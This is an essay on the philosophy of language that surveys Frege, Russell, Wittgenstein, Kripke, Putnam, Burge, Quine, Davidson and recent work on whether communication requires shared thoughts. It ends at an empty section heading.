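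Herbert Garner knows only that Dr Lauben was born on 13 September 1875 in a certain town, and that nobody else was. Peter doesn't know this, and Garner doesn't know where Lauben lives. They use the name for the same man without knowing that they do, so Frege said that they don't speak the same language as far as this name is concerned. To show the difference, he gave each man his own version of the name, "Dr Lauben" for Peter and "Gustav Lauben" for Garner. Garner might then believe that Dr Lauben has been wounded and, misled by false reports, deny that Gustav Lauben has. Since he can accept one thought and reject the other, they are different thoughts.

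By this standard very few people speak the same language. Owens (1995) points out in *Understanding names* that almost any name has users who identify its bearer in quite different ways, and he mentions recent philosophers who have set a lower standard. One of them, Gareth Evans, held that understanding a name requires thinking of the right object, but doubted that it requires thinking of it in any particular way. The course handout *Thought* (2019) gives a contrasting case, in which Ludwig Anders thinks "Gustav Lauben" is the name of a colleague in another city. He calls Peter a liar because he saw that colleague in good health that morning. Anders has misunderstood Peter, but Garner, who has the right man in mind and merely knows different facts about him, has not.

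As with Russell's Piccadilly, one may doubt whether a difference in knowledge is a difference in meaning. Frege has a better defence than Russell had, because here the difference has a practical consequence. Until Garner learns that the doctor in the house is the man with that birthday, he may fail to connect what Peter tells him with what he already knows. Still, it seems more natural to say that Garner must learn something about Dr Lauben than that he must learn another language. Frege admitted that it often doesn't matter whether everyone attaches the same sense to a name, and that the different thoughts that result are always either all true or all false. So Peter and Garner could contradict each other about the doctor's wound, though on Frege's account they would share no thought about it.

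### Thoughts that only one person can have

Dr Lauben's own remark raises a further problem. Frege wrote that everyone is given to himself in a special and original way in which he is given to nobody else. When Lauben thinks that he has been wounded, he probably thinks of himself in this way, and then only he can grasp his thought. To tell others, he has to use "I" in a sense that they can grasp too, such as "the person who is speaking to you at this moment".

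Bermúdez, who broadly follows Frege, rejects this conclusion. If you tell me "I'm tired", I learn something that I could repeat to you as "You're tired". Bermúdez holds that "I" and "you" can have the same sense in such a case. Frege had similarly said that if I use the word "today" to express a thought now, I have to use "yesterday" to express the same thought tomorrow.

Valente defends private first-person thoughts with an example. Ann and Bill are perfectly rational and have told each other everything they believe and want. They have agreed that if a bear attacks one of them, that person will curl up on the ground and the other will run for help. A bear chases Ann, so she curls up and Bill runs. Valente argues that perfectly rational people with all the same beliefs and desires would have the same reasons for acting, but Ann and Bill have different reasons. They agree about everything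 that can be said without "I" or "you", so their reasons must differ because Ann's thought "I am about to be attacked" is not the same thought as Bill's "You are about to be attacked".

One could reply that people's reasons also depend on what each can do, so Ann and Bill might share every belief and still have reason to act differently. Valente thinks earlier papers have refuted this reply. He acknowledges that one could also deny that first-person thoughts are true or false absolutely, and treat them as properties that people ascribe to themselves.

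Bermúdez argues that to gain knowledge from another person's words, a hearer typically has to think the same thought as the speaker. Valente answers with an example in which he tells a man called Johannes "I'm human" on Monday and again on Tuesday. Johannes understands him both times but doesn't recognise him on Tuesday, so Johannes could rationally believe one remark and doubt the other. By Frege's test, Johannes has two different thoughts, though Valente expressed the same one twice.

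If Valente is right, there are some thoughts that only one person can think. That need not make them ideas in Frege's sense. Valente quotes Evans's view that a thought nobody else can share may still exist, and be true or false, whether or not anyone is thinking it. Frege's argument about Pythagoras's theorem would still stand, but it could no longer show that everyone can think every thought.

### Where Frege and Russell disagree

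Neither Frege nor Russell thought that words stand for images in the speaker's mind. Both allowed that people can think of one man through different facts about him and still talk about him. Dayley, in *By Godel I do not mean Schmidt*, attributes to both the view that a name picks out its object by a description. This view fits Frege's examples of Aristotle and Dr Lauben. It fits less well with his remark about how each person is given to himself, since a man could know that a description fitted somebody without realising that it fitted himself.

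Frege and Russell disagreed about what lies between a speaker and the thing he is talking about. Frege held that it is a sense, which anyone who knows the language well enough can grasp. Russell posited no intermediary, only the objects of acquaintance themselves, so people acquainted with different things cannot have the whole of a proposition in common. In Frege's perfect language, a name would have one sense for everybody, whereas the vocabulary of Russell's would be largely private. Frege tolerated differences of sense in everyday talk as a defect that usually does no harm, while Russell thought everyday talk would be impossible without them.

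Frege and Russell would disagree even about Peter and Lingens, who both think of Dr Lauben as the only doctor in a certain house. Frege said that the two men have the same thought. Russell would have asked how each man identifies the house, and expected their descriptions to rest on different sights and memories. Frege could reply that sights and memories are only ideas. But if Peter knew the house from the street and Lingens knew it from the garden, and neither realised it was the same house, Frege's own reasoning about Garner would imply that they have different thoughts. Frege avoided this problem by supposing that both men know the house, but he did not say how similar their ways of knowing it must be.

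## Can speakers share a meaning when their ideas of the thing differ?

Frege and Russell looked for the meaning of a word in what an individual speaker grasps or is aware of. Several later philosophers thought instead that a word's meaning depends on how a community uses it and on what that community's surroundings contain. On this view, two people can mean the same thing by a word even if they think of the thing quite differently.

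### The beetle in the box

Pain looks like the hardest case for such a view, because nobody can feel anyone else's pain. Someone might say that he knows what "pain" means only from his own pains. In section 293 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein answers this claim by imagining a community where everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person says he knows what a beetle is only by looking at his own. The boxes might all contain different things, and the thing in a box might keep changing.

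Now suppose that "beetle" has an established use among these people. A mother might tell her son not to leave his beetle on the bus, and he would know to pick up his box. Wittgenstein concluded that the word would not name the thing in the box. People use it the same way whatever the boxes contain, even if some are empty, so the contents contribute nothing to its meaning.

The story suggests an answer to Locke's problem about the violet and the marigold. If two men agree on which flowers to call "blue" and on which cloth matches them, the word has the same use for both. How the violet looks to each man is like the beetle, and they can share the meaning of "blue" even if the violet looks different to them. Wittgenstein (1953) generalised the point, saying that for a large class of cases, though not all, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language".

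Pain may not be like the thing in the box. Slovaronline's *Beetle in the Box*, a short dictionary entry, says the analogy doesn't perfectly suit Wittgenstein's purpose. A beetle shut in its box need not affect how its owner behaves, whereas pain makes people groan and hold the sore place. But Wittgenstein did not deny that people have pains. He was arguing against treating "pain" as a label that each person attaches to a private object. He thought that, on this view, the object would be irrelevant to the word's meaning. A child can learn the word from adults who don't feel what he feels because everyone can observe groans and injuries.

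The feeling may still contribute to the meaning of "pain". Someone who never felt anything when injured, but had learned when to groan, would seem to have missed part of what the word means. Russell thought that people who cannot see red also miss part of what "red" means.

Wittgenstein also attacked the idea that a person could have a meaning all to himself. In *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2012), the philosopher Bruce Hauptli quotes Wittgenstein's description of a language whose words refer to what only the speaker can know, so that nobody else can understand it. Suppose a man writes "S" on a calendar whenever he has a certain sensation, which he cannot connect with anything that other people could observe. A week later he writes "S" again. He has used the sign correctly only if the sensation is the same as before, but he has only his impression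 that it is. Whatever seems right to him will be right, and Wittgenstein concluded that we cannot talk about "right" here at all.

If the argument works, it threatens Russell's perfect language, in which only the speaker could understand most of the names. The argument's weak point is the inference that because the man cannot check whether he is right, there is nothing for him to be right about. A castaway can misremember the colour of a bird he saw last year, even if nobody will ever correct him. A defender of Wittgenstein would answer that somebody else could have seen the bird, but nobody else could have had the sensation. The argument therefore persuades only those who already think that a word has no correct use unless somebody could, in principle, detect a mistake.

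### How a name reaches people who know very little

People use "blue" and "pain" every day when the things themselves are present. It is harder to see how public use could connect a name to one distant or dead person rather than another. Kripke addressed this problem in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. He argued against the view, which he traced to Frege and Russell, that a name refers to whoever fits the description or cluster of descriptions the speaker has in mind.

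Many people can say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something". That fits thousands of people, yet Kripke thought they still use the name for Feynman. Others have a description that fits exactly one person, but it may be the wrong person. Many people know the logician Kurt Gödel only as the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had really done the work and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript. If "Gödel" referred to whoever fitted the description, these people would be talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought they would plainly be talking about Gödel and saying something false about him. He also gave the real example of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whom some people know only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first.

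Kripke argued that it would be circular to defend the descriptions by saying that people think of Gödel as the man who generally gets the credit for the proof. If everyone used the name that way, they would be crediting whoever they credit, and the name would not refer to any particular man.

In Kripke's picture, a name starts with an initial "baptism", at which someone gives it to a person or thing. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk to others, and the name passes along a chain of speakers. A speaker at the far end can refer to the man even after forgetting where they heard the name. The reference depends on the chain that actually brought the name to the speaker, even if the speaker is mistaken about it. Someone who got "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator, but thinks he got it from a friend who uses it for a German spy, still refers to the orator.

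People at different points in the chain therefore share a reference, even if they share no description of the man and their beliefs about him are mostly false. Their states of mind still matter, because each person who receives the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he got it from. Kripke pointed out that he would break the chain if he heard "Napoleon" and gave the name to his pet aardvark. Having a chain isn't always enough, either. One leads from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name today probably aren't talking about him. Kripke didn't state exact conditions for a chain to succeed, and claimed only to have given a better picture than the one he was attacking.

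### Water, elms and beeches

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam extended this approach to general words in his 1975 essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'". The reference of a general word is everything the word is true of, so the reference of "water" is all the water there is. Putnam said earlier philosophers had assumed both that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state and that a word's meaning determines its reference. If both assumptions were true, two people in exactly the same psychological state could not use a word for different things. Putnam thought Frege was also committed to this conclusion. Frege had placed thoughts outside anyone's mind, but whether a person grasped one still depended on that person's mind alone.

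To show that the assumptions cannot both be true, Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours where people even speak English. The liquid in its lakes and rivers tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it isn't H₂O. Its formula is long and complicated, so Putnam shortened it to XYZ. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could discover the difference, a man on Earth called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth might have had all the same beliefs, feelings and images connected with the word "water". Putnam held that Oscar was nevertheless talking about H₂O, and his double about XYZ.

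Putnam rejected the objection that "water" covered both liquids in 1750. He argued that when we point at a glass and say "This is water", we mean that anything else counts as water only if it is the same liquid as this and the other stuff we call "water". It may take centuries of research to find out whether it is. Similarly, he argued that if Archimedes had called another metal "gold" because it passed every test he knew, Archimedes would have been wrong, and would probably have agreed if we had shown him that it behaved differently from his other samples. This is plausible for water and gold, but speakers don't always classify things by their hidden structure. English speakers, for example, call two different minerals "jade".

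In another example, Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and said his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet his word "elm" referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, so the two words differed in reference even though his concepts were the same. He also shared these references with foresters, whose concepts of the trees were very different from his. He concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

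He explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings, and some sell them, but only a few need to know how to test whether a ring is really gold. Everyone else can use the word because they can rely on the people who know. If Locke's four speakers, who have different ideas of gold, all defer to the same experts, "gold" has one reference for all of them, and the child who applied the word to a peacock's tail was making a mistake about gold.

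A speaker can't leave everything to the experts. There isn't much point in discussing tigers with somebody who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. Putnam thought that a community requires its members to know a *stereotype*, a conventional idea of what a thing of that kind is like. English speakers have to know that tigers are supposed to have stripes, but they need to know little more about elms than that they are common trees that lose their leaves. Other communities could require more. Putnam imagined a tribe whose members count as knowing the word for elms only if they can tell elms from beeches, and he said that "elm" would be only an approximate translation of their word.

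Putnam included both the stereotype and the reference in a word's meaning. David Lewis, as Putnam understood him, preferred to leave out the reference and say that "water" has the same meaning on both planets but stands for different things, much as "I" does for different speakers. Putnam objected that "elm" and "beech" would then have the same meaning for him. By Putnam's standard, two English speakers can mean exactly the same thing by "elm", because the community requires them to know so little about elms. Anything else they know or imagine about elms isn't part of the word's meaning.

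### Arthritis in the thigh

Putnam's examples concern what words stand for. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) argued that the community also helps to determine what people believe. He imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The patient tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he accepts this and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

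Burge then asked us to imagine that the patient had lived the same life, with the same pains and the same words in his head, in a community where "arthritis" also covers certain ailments outside the joints. According to Burge, the man would not have believed that he had arthritis in his thigh, because nobody around him had a word that meant arthritis and he could hardly have formed the notion on his own. His sentence about "arthritis" in his thigh would have expressed a different belief, which might well have been true. Since only the community has changed, the content of the man's beliefs must depend partly on the community.

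If Burge is right, the patient and his doctor share the concept of arthritis even though the patient doesn't fully understand it. This explains why the doctor's answer contradicts what the patient feared. A critic of Burge could say that the patient had his own concept, which covered aches in both joints and thighs, and that the doctor only taught him how other people use the word. The patient's reaction counts somewhat against this. If he had only misused a word, he could have said, "Call it what you like, I've got the same thing in my thigh." Instead he gave up his view and asked what else could be wrong with his thigh.

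The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now". That is plausible if externalism means only that reference depends partly on a speaker's surroundings and community, but Burge's extension of externalism to beliefs is more contentious. In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey argues that Burge's argument doesn't come close to showing what philosophers on both sides have claimed it shows.

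Frege's test for thoughts also raises a problem for the view that the community supplies a word's meaning. Before he saw the doctor, the patient believed "I have arthritis in my thigh" but would presumably have denied "I have an inflammation of the joints in my thigh". If "arthritis" just means inflammation of the joints, he had two thoughts where the doctor has one. Putnam noticed a similar result in his own theory, which makes "beech" and the German "Buche" exact synonyms even though someone who speaks both languages might not know this. Such a speaker could read "beech" on a sign and believe that the tree is a beech without believing that it is a *Buche*. A meaning that the community supplies is therefore not a thought in Frege's sense, because a person can have the meaning without seeing what follows from it.

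### Piccadilly again

The foreigner in Russell's lecture got the name "Piccadilly" from a travelling Londoner and presumably means to use it for the same street. On Kripke's account, that is enough for the name to refer to Piccadilly when the foreigner uses it, so the two men can contradict each other about the street. Russell did not think that referring to the same street gave them the same meaning, but on Kripke's account the name has no further meaning that a description could give.

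They still don't think of Piccadilly in the same way. Suppose a friend drives the foreigner along it without telling him its name. He may think "This street is crowded" while still believing that Piccadilly is nearly empty at this hour. A Londoner who recognised the street could not rationally believe both. Externalism explains how the two men can talk about one street and disagree about it, but it doesn't show that they have the same thoughts.

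### Rabbits, or parts of rabbits?

All these accounts assume that a community's use of a word, together with its surroundings, connects the word with one kind of thing. The American philosopher W. V. Quine denied this in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary, an interpreter or any related language. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word out on many occasions and finds that people assent to it exactly when an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit", so he translates it as "rabbit".

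*Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* reproduces Quine's objection that the native word "gavagai" might apply to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to attached rabbit parts, instead of to whole rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit stage and an attached rabbit part, so people would assent to "gavagai" on exactly the same occasions whichever it meant. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of it. The linguist can't just ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one either. As the encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman* explains, he would first have to translate the native word for "same", and it might mean "belongs to the same series as". In that case the speakers could still be talking about stages.

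Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, takes Quine to conclude that there is no fact of the matter about which of these things the word refers to, not merely that the linguist might guess wrong. This is a serious challenge to Kripke and Putnam, because a chain of speakers that leads back to a rabbit also leads back to rabbit parts. Putnam assumed that when we point at a glass and say "This is water", the hearer takes us to mean the liquid, but Quine would ask what makes the word "liquid" mean liquid.

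Williams names Gareth Evans among the philosophers who have offered counterexamples. An argument like Evans's is based on how words combine. Suppose the linguist has learned the word for "white", and there is a brown rabbit with one white foot nearby. If "gavagai" means an attached rabbit part, people should agree that there is a white gavagai, because the foot is one. If they agree only when the whole rabbit is white, "rabbit" is the better translation.

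A translator can still save his version by taking the word for "white" to mean "part of a white animal", but he will then have to make similar changes to "runs", "furry" and many other words. The counterexample shows that "rabbit" gives a much simpler account of how people talk than rival translations, which need many such adjustments. We can conclude that "rabbit" is correct only if we think the simplest account is the true one. Most of us accept simplicity as evidence in other sciences, so it seems reasonable to accept it here, but Quine's opponents have not proved that the evidence rules out every other translation.

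Even if Quine was right, two people need not mean different things by "rabbit". His rival translations agree about which whole sentences are true. If no fact settles whether my word refers to rabbits or to their parts, and none settles it for yours, then no fact makes our words differ in reference. We could still share everything that use can settle, including when to say there is a rabbit in the garden. But Quine does threaten Kripke and Putnam's idea that we also share a definite reference.

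### A nice derangement of epitaphs

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that speakers need a common language. His essay *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* takes its title from Mrs Malaprop, who confuses similar-sounding words in a play by Sheridan. When she says "a nice derangement of epitaphs", she means a nice arrangement of epithets. No dictionary gives her words that meaning, but a hearer can easily understand her because their usual meaning makes no sense and they sound like the words she intended.

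Davidson thought that something like this happens whenever we hear a new name or nickname, or a slip of the tongue. A hearer's *prior theory* is how he is prepared to interpret a speaker before she speaks, and his *passing theory* is how he actually interprets her. Before Mrs Malaprop speaks, her hearer is prepared to take "epitaph" to mean an inscription on a tomb. Once he has understood her, he takes it to mean "epithet", at least for that remark. The speaker's prior theory is what she believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and her passing theory is the one she intends him to use.

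For communication to succeed, speaker and hearer must have the same passing theory, but neither of them learned it in advance, since it may hold for only one remark. They did learn their prior theories in advance, but these needn't match. Many philosophers describe a language as something both learned in advance and shared, and Davidson found nothing that was both. He concluded that there is no such thing as a language, "if a language is anything like what many philosophers and linguists have supposed". He was denying that people understand each other by applying a system of rules they all learned beforehand, not that they speak English.

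It doesn't follow that a speaker can make a word mean whatever she likes. Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that by "glory" he means "a nice knockdown argument". Davidson said that Humpty Dumpty cannot mean this, because he knows Alice has no way of working it out. But a philosopher who ended a reply to a critic with "There's glory for you" could mean this by "glory" if the two of them had just been discussing Humpty Dumpty.

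The philosopher Michael Dummett objected, as Lepore and Ludwig report, that this argument would undercut Davidson's own work on meaning. Davidson had tried to explain how the truth conditions of a language's sentences depend on the meanings of their parts, which seems to require that languages exist. But he can still say that such a theory describes how one person understands another at a given moment. Even a passing theory needs rules for combining words, because someone who takes "epitaph" to mean "epithet" must do so in every sentence where the new meaning applies.

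A better reply is that the hearer can work out what Mrs Malaprop means only because he already knows the words "arrangement" and "epithets", and knows that "epitaphs" usually means something else. Davidson accepted that earlier learning is essential, and insisted only that speaker and hearer need not have learned the same things. He is right that it need not be exactly the same, and two people with no common language can sometimes work out what each other means. But if they had to guess at every word, they would not get far in a conversation about mortgages. The malapropism shows that a common language isn't sufficient for understanding and need not be perfectly common, but it doesn't show that we could do without one in practice.

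The elm example raises another difficulty for Davidson's view. If what Putnam's words mean depends on how he intends his hearer to take them, his intention must pick out elms and not beeches, but nothing he knows about the trees distinguishes the two. He can intend to talk about the trees that other English speakers call "elms", but then his intention relies on an established use of the word, which is part of the common language that Davidson wanted to do without.

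Despite his doubts about language, Davidson said that understanding is complete only if the speaker's and hearer's passing theories coincide. He added that communication can be more or less successful, since a hearer may get much of what someone says right and some of it wrong.

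## Does communication need identical thoughts, or only similar ones?

Davidson claims that understanding is complete only when speaker and hearer interpret the words in the same way. This is a version of an older idea, the *thought-transfer model*, on which communication succeeds only if the hearer comes to have the same thought the speaker expressed. Verdejo (2026), in *Sharing Thoughts about Sharing Thoughts*, traces this model to Locke and Frege.

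The model is attractive because it explains a lot simply. Suppose a woman tells her brother that the last train has gone. If he comes away with a different thought, she doesn't seem to have told him what she meant to. If he has the same thought, he can believe it, deny it or pass it on unchanged, and if he remembers it, he can change his mind about it tomorrow.

### Peter, Petra and Paderewski

Ignacy Paderewski was a celebrated pianist and a Polish politician. In a story Kripke published in 1979, a man called Peter hears about the pianist and later, from different people, about the politician. Peter doubts that politicians ever have musical talent, so he concludes that there are two men called Paderewski. Kripke asked whether Peter believes that Paderewski has musical talent. Valente and Onofri (2021), in *A Puzzle about Communication*, asked instead whether Peter can understand Petra, a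 speaker who knows there is only one Paderewski.

Petra and Peter are at a concert where Paderewski has just played. Petra says, "Paderewski has musical talent," and Peter agrees. Later they hear Paderewski speak at a political rally, and Petra repeats the sentence. This time Peter assumes she means a politician with the same name, and he thinks she is wrong.

Peter has made a mistake about the world, but he isn't irrational. He could be a leading logician who is careful never to contradict himself. His rationality matters because of Frege's test for thoughts, which philosophers now call *Frege's Constraint*: two thoughts are different if a rational person can accept one while rejecting the other.

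1. Petra expresses the same thought, *t*, at the concert and at the rally.
2. Peter understands her both times.
3. By the thought-transfer model, the thought Peter has at the concert, *t*₁, is identical with *t*, and so is the thought he has at the rally, *t*₂.
4. Identity is transitive, so *t*₁ is identical with *t*₂.
5. Peter rationally accepts *t*₁ and rejects *t*₂, so by Frege's Constraint they are different thoughts.

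The last two steps contradict each other. To avoid the contradiction, we have to deny that Petra expressed one thought, deny that Peter understood her, or give up either Frege's Constraint or the thought-transfer model.

### Did Peter understand?

The philosopher Samuel Cumming holds that people communicate only if the symbols in their minds line up one to one. Peter has two symbols for Paderewski and Petra has one, so Cumming's account implies that Peter didn't communicate with Petra.

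Valente and Onofri reply with a story about Paderewski. He overhears his friends say that Paderewski has musical talent, and modestly infers that they mean some other Paderewski. He misunderstands them this time. But he now has two symbols where his friends have one, so on Cumming's account he would misunderstand them every time they used his name, even when he knew they were talking about him. Onofri's earlier paper *The Publicity of Thought* (2017) makes a similar objection about names that many people share. Two people can talk about a John Smith they both know without finding out how many other John Smiths each has heard of.

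Even if Peter's confusion over the name did stop him from understanding, the same puzzle arises with the word "I". Suppose a man at a party says, "I have musical talent," and Peter believes him. A few hours later, the same man says it from a stage. Peter is too far away to recognise him and takes the remark for a politician's boast. Peter surely understood both remarks. Otherwise we would fail to understand "I" whenever we didn't recognise a speaker we had met before.

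Another version, about the word "water", is less convincing. In 1750, Petra and a friend both say, "There's water in the glass." Peter, who knows some chemistry, wrongly believes that Petra comes from Putnam's Twin Earth and that her word "water" stands for XYZ. He thinks the glass contains H₂O, so he accepts the friend's remark and rejects Petra's. Valente and Onofri say that Peter understands both women, even though he is wrong about what Petra's word refers to and what would make her sentence true. It is hard to see why that counts as understanding her, especially since they later explain understanding in terms of the hearer's knowledge that he and the speaker refer to the same thing.

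### One belief or two?

Valente and Onofri argue that Petra expressed the same thought at the concert and the rally, because she formed a belief about Paderewski once, kept it, and expressed it twice. They contrast her with someone who meets Bob and says "He is a lawyer," then fails to recognise him in the street a few days later and says "He is a lawyer" again because of the way he carries himself. That person has formed two beliefs about Bob, but Petra knew all along that she was talking about the same man.

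This is persuasive for the name but less so for "I". For Frege, "I" in conversation means something like "the person who is speaking to you at this moment". The man spoke at different moments at the party and the rally, so on Frege's view he could have expressed two thoughts even if he had only one belief about his talent. Frege could treat the name differently, and say that Peter and Petra don't quite speak the same language where "Paderewski" is concerned, as he said of the two men who knew different facts about Dr Lauben. He would then have a different answer to each version. Valente and Onofri reasonably prefer a single solution that covers every version, but that doesn't refute someone who thinks that names and "I" work differently. The bigger problem for Frege is that Peter would sometimes fail to understand Petra in an ordinary conversation about a pianist.

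R. M. Sainsbury and Michael Tye give up Frege's Constraint instead, and hold that two concepts are the same if they have the same origin. Both of Peter's concepts of Paderewski go back to when somebody gave Paderewski his name, so Peter accepts and rejects a single thought. He is still rational, because he doesn't know it is a single thought. But this solution doesn't work if Petra points out the man at the party and then the man on the stage, saying "You have musical talent" to him each time. Peter's ways of thinking of the man then come from two sightings, not from a name. Sainsbury and Tye themselves say that someone who sees parts of one long ship through different windows, and takes them for different ships, has different concepts.

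Denying that sameness of thought is transitive does not help either. Numerical identity is transitive, so if "same thought" names a relation that is not, that relation must be weaker than identity, and anyone who uses the phrase this way has already given up the thought-transfer model. Valente and Onofri conclude that we should drop the model. Doing so is the simplest way to deal with every version at once, and it lets us say, as we naturally would, that Peter understood Petra both times and was wrong about Paderewski.

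### Hitting on the right man by luck

Even if the hearer needn't have the speaker's thought, he must do more than think of the right thing. The philosopher Brian Loar described a case in 1976 that shows this. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. A man is being interviewed on television, and neither realises that he is the man from the train. Smith says, "He is a stockbroker," meaning the man on television, but Jones takes him to mean the man on the train.

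Jones has the right man in mind, and Smith's remark is true in exactly the circumstances Jones thinks it is. But he has misunderstood Smith. If the television had been showing someone else, Jones would still have thought of the man on the train, and would have had the wrong man in mind.

Peter doesn't depend on luck, because he knows at the concert that Petra is talking about the man who has just played, and at the rally that she is talking about the man who has just spoken. Of the possible replacements for the thought-transfer model that Valente and Onofri mention, the simplest is that speaker and hearer must *know* that they are referring to the same thing. This distinguishes Peter from Jones without requiring anyone to share a thought. Speaker and hearer don't need a theory of reference either, since, as Onofri points out, the hearer need only be able to judge that the speaker is thinking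 about the same thing as he is.

### Can thoughts be public because they are linked?

In his earlier paper, Onofri had used much the same idea to defend shared thoughts. He called two thoughts *linked* if the people who have them know that the thoughts are about the same thing and ascribe the same property to it. He then proposed that linked thoughts are the same thought.

Onofri applied this to an example from the philosopher Richard Heck. Rose looks at a bottle from one side and says, "That bottle is half-empty." Al, looking from the other side, agrees. If Al later walked round to Rose's side, he might not recognise the bottle and might deny that it was half-empty. By Frege's Constraint, he would then have two thoughts about it. Heck assumed that Al's thought from Rose's side is the one that matches hers, because they see the bottle from the same angle, and concluded that Al had understood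 Rose without sharing her thought. On Onofri's account, Al shares her thought while they look at the bottle together, because they know they are looking at one bottle. His later thought isn't hers, even though the bottle looks to him just as it looked to her.

The account therefore makes similarity much less important than one might expect. In another of Loar's cases, Paul speaks good English and understands "arthritis" correctly. He learns the word "arthrite" in France, doesn't realise it means the same thing, and believes he has *arthrite* in his thigh. When he discusses *arthrite* with a bilingual doctor, his thought is linked to the doctor's because he defers to her about what the word covers. His beliefs about "arthritis" are closer to hers, but they aren't the ones under discussion.

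Being linked can't be the same as being identical, because linking isn't transitive. Suppose Anna knows only that Superman is Clark Kent, Carl knows only that Superman is Kal-El, and Beth knows both. Anna's thought can be linked to Beth's, and Beth's to Carl's, without Anna and Carl knowing that they are thinking about the same man. Onofri therefore counted two thoughts as the same if a chain of links of any length connects them.

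This brings back the Paderewski puzzle. Peter's thought at the concert is linked to the thought Petra expressed there. Her memory links that thought to the one she expressed at the rally, which is linked to Peter's second thought. This chain makes Peter's two thoughts identical, which Frege's Constraint forbids. Onofri's examples avoid this problem because they include no one like Petra, who talks to the confused person about both of his supposed objects. Valente and Onofri say in their joint paper that they partly depart from Onofri's earlier view. Linking still seems a good account of what communication needs, but not of what makes two thoughts identical.

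### Rival views of sharing

Philosophers still disagree about whether communication requires shared thoughts. *Sharing thoughts* (Bermúdez, Valente and Verdejo, 2025) collects fourteen essays on the subject. According to Verdejo, some of the contributors think that people who communicate literally share thoughts, and others think it is enough for their different thoughts to be related in the right way. One contributor, Aidan Gray, calls such thoughts "same-ish".

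Simon Prosser argues that two people can have literally the same thought even when one says "here" and the other says "there" about the same place. He thinks they can hold that thought in different ways, which explains why they act differently. On this view, Ann, whom the bear is chasing, and Bill, who runs for help, could share the thought that Ann is about to be attacked, although only Ann thinks of it as being about herself. *Critical Notice*, a 2026 review of the volume, questions whether we need the shared thought. If Ann and Bill understand each other because they have worked together to make clear whom they mean, that cooperation can explain their success, and the difference between their thoughts can explain their actions.

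Frege's Constraint only compares thoughts that one person has at one time, so it can't settle whether two people share a thought. François Recanati extends it to two people by proposing, roughly, that if one person accepts a thought and another rejects a thought, and they aren't disagreeing, then the thoughts are different. The *Critical Notice* objects that this seems circular, because someone who explains disagreement by shared thoughts can't use disagreement to decide which thoughts people share.

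Kit Fine's alternative begins with reasoning inside one mind. From "Paderewski plays the piano" and "Paderewski gives speeches", Petra can infer at once that somebody does both. Peter can't, because he would first need to learn that the pianist is the politician. If Petra needed a further premise that the two names stand for one man, she would need another to connect the names in that premise with those in the first two, and so on without end. At some point a thinker must simply treat two thoughts as about the same thing. Fine calls thoughts that stand in this relation *coordinated*, and his followers think thoughts can be coordinated between people too.

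Another contributor, Goodman, doubts that communication needs such a relation between people. She defends a Russellian view, which explains what people share by the things their words are about. According to the review, she adds only that the exchange must be of a reliable kind. She also argues that a shared sense wouldn't be enough. If sameness of sense is transitive, confused people like Peter can link two speakers so that they count as attaching the same sense to "Paderewski", even though they would have the same man in mind only by luck.

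The reviewer answers that a hearer must at least treat his new belief as about whatever the speaker's words were about, or the endless series of premises begins again. That is probably right, but Jones did the same when he took Smith to be talking about the man on the train. A hearer can take a shared reference for granted and be right only by luck, so Goodman's requirement of reliability seems necessary whichever side is right about coordination.

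### If every belief is part of the meaning

All these accounts assume that two people could in principle have the same thought. If semantic holism is true, this is almost impossible. Semantic holism is the view that what a word means for a speaker depends on all, or very many, of the speaker's other words and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) sets out a common argument for it. Some inferences seem to belong to a word's meaning, since a person who refused to infer "It's an animal" from "It's a squirrel" would hardly understand "squirrel". But nobody has found a generally accepted way to separate these inferences from those that only reflect our beliefs about squirrels, so the holist concludes that they all belong to the meaning. "Squirrel" is connected with "animal", "animal" with "koala" and "koala" with "Australia", so on this view the meaning of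 every word ends up depending on every other.

On this view, two people mean the same by "squirrel" only if they agree about everything. People who agreed about everything would understand each other perfectly but have nothing to tell each other. Russell similarly claimed that shared meanings would end conversation.

But even if all our beliefs help determine what a word means, different sets of beliefs could determine the same meaning, just as different vote counts can elect the same candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the holist must assume that every change in what determines a meaning also changes the meaning. Putnam would reject this assumption, since he and the forester use "elm" for the same trees despite their different beliefs.

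Most holists think a husband and wife can talk about cats without meaning precisely the same thing by "cat". The couple share most of their beliefs about cats, so they mean something extremely similar. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore have long objected to this reply. The couple can share the belief that cats are animals only if they mean the same thing by "animal", and holism rules that out too. If the holist says that they only have similar beliefs about animals, we can ask what makes those beliefs similar. It seems that at some point the holist has to rely on the identical content he hoped to avoid.

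### A word and its neighbours

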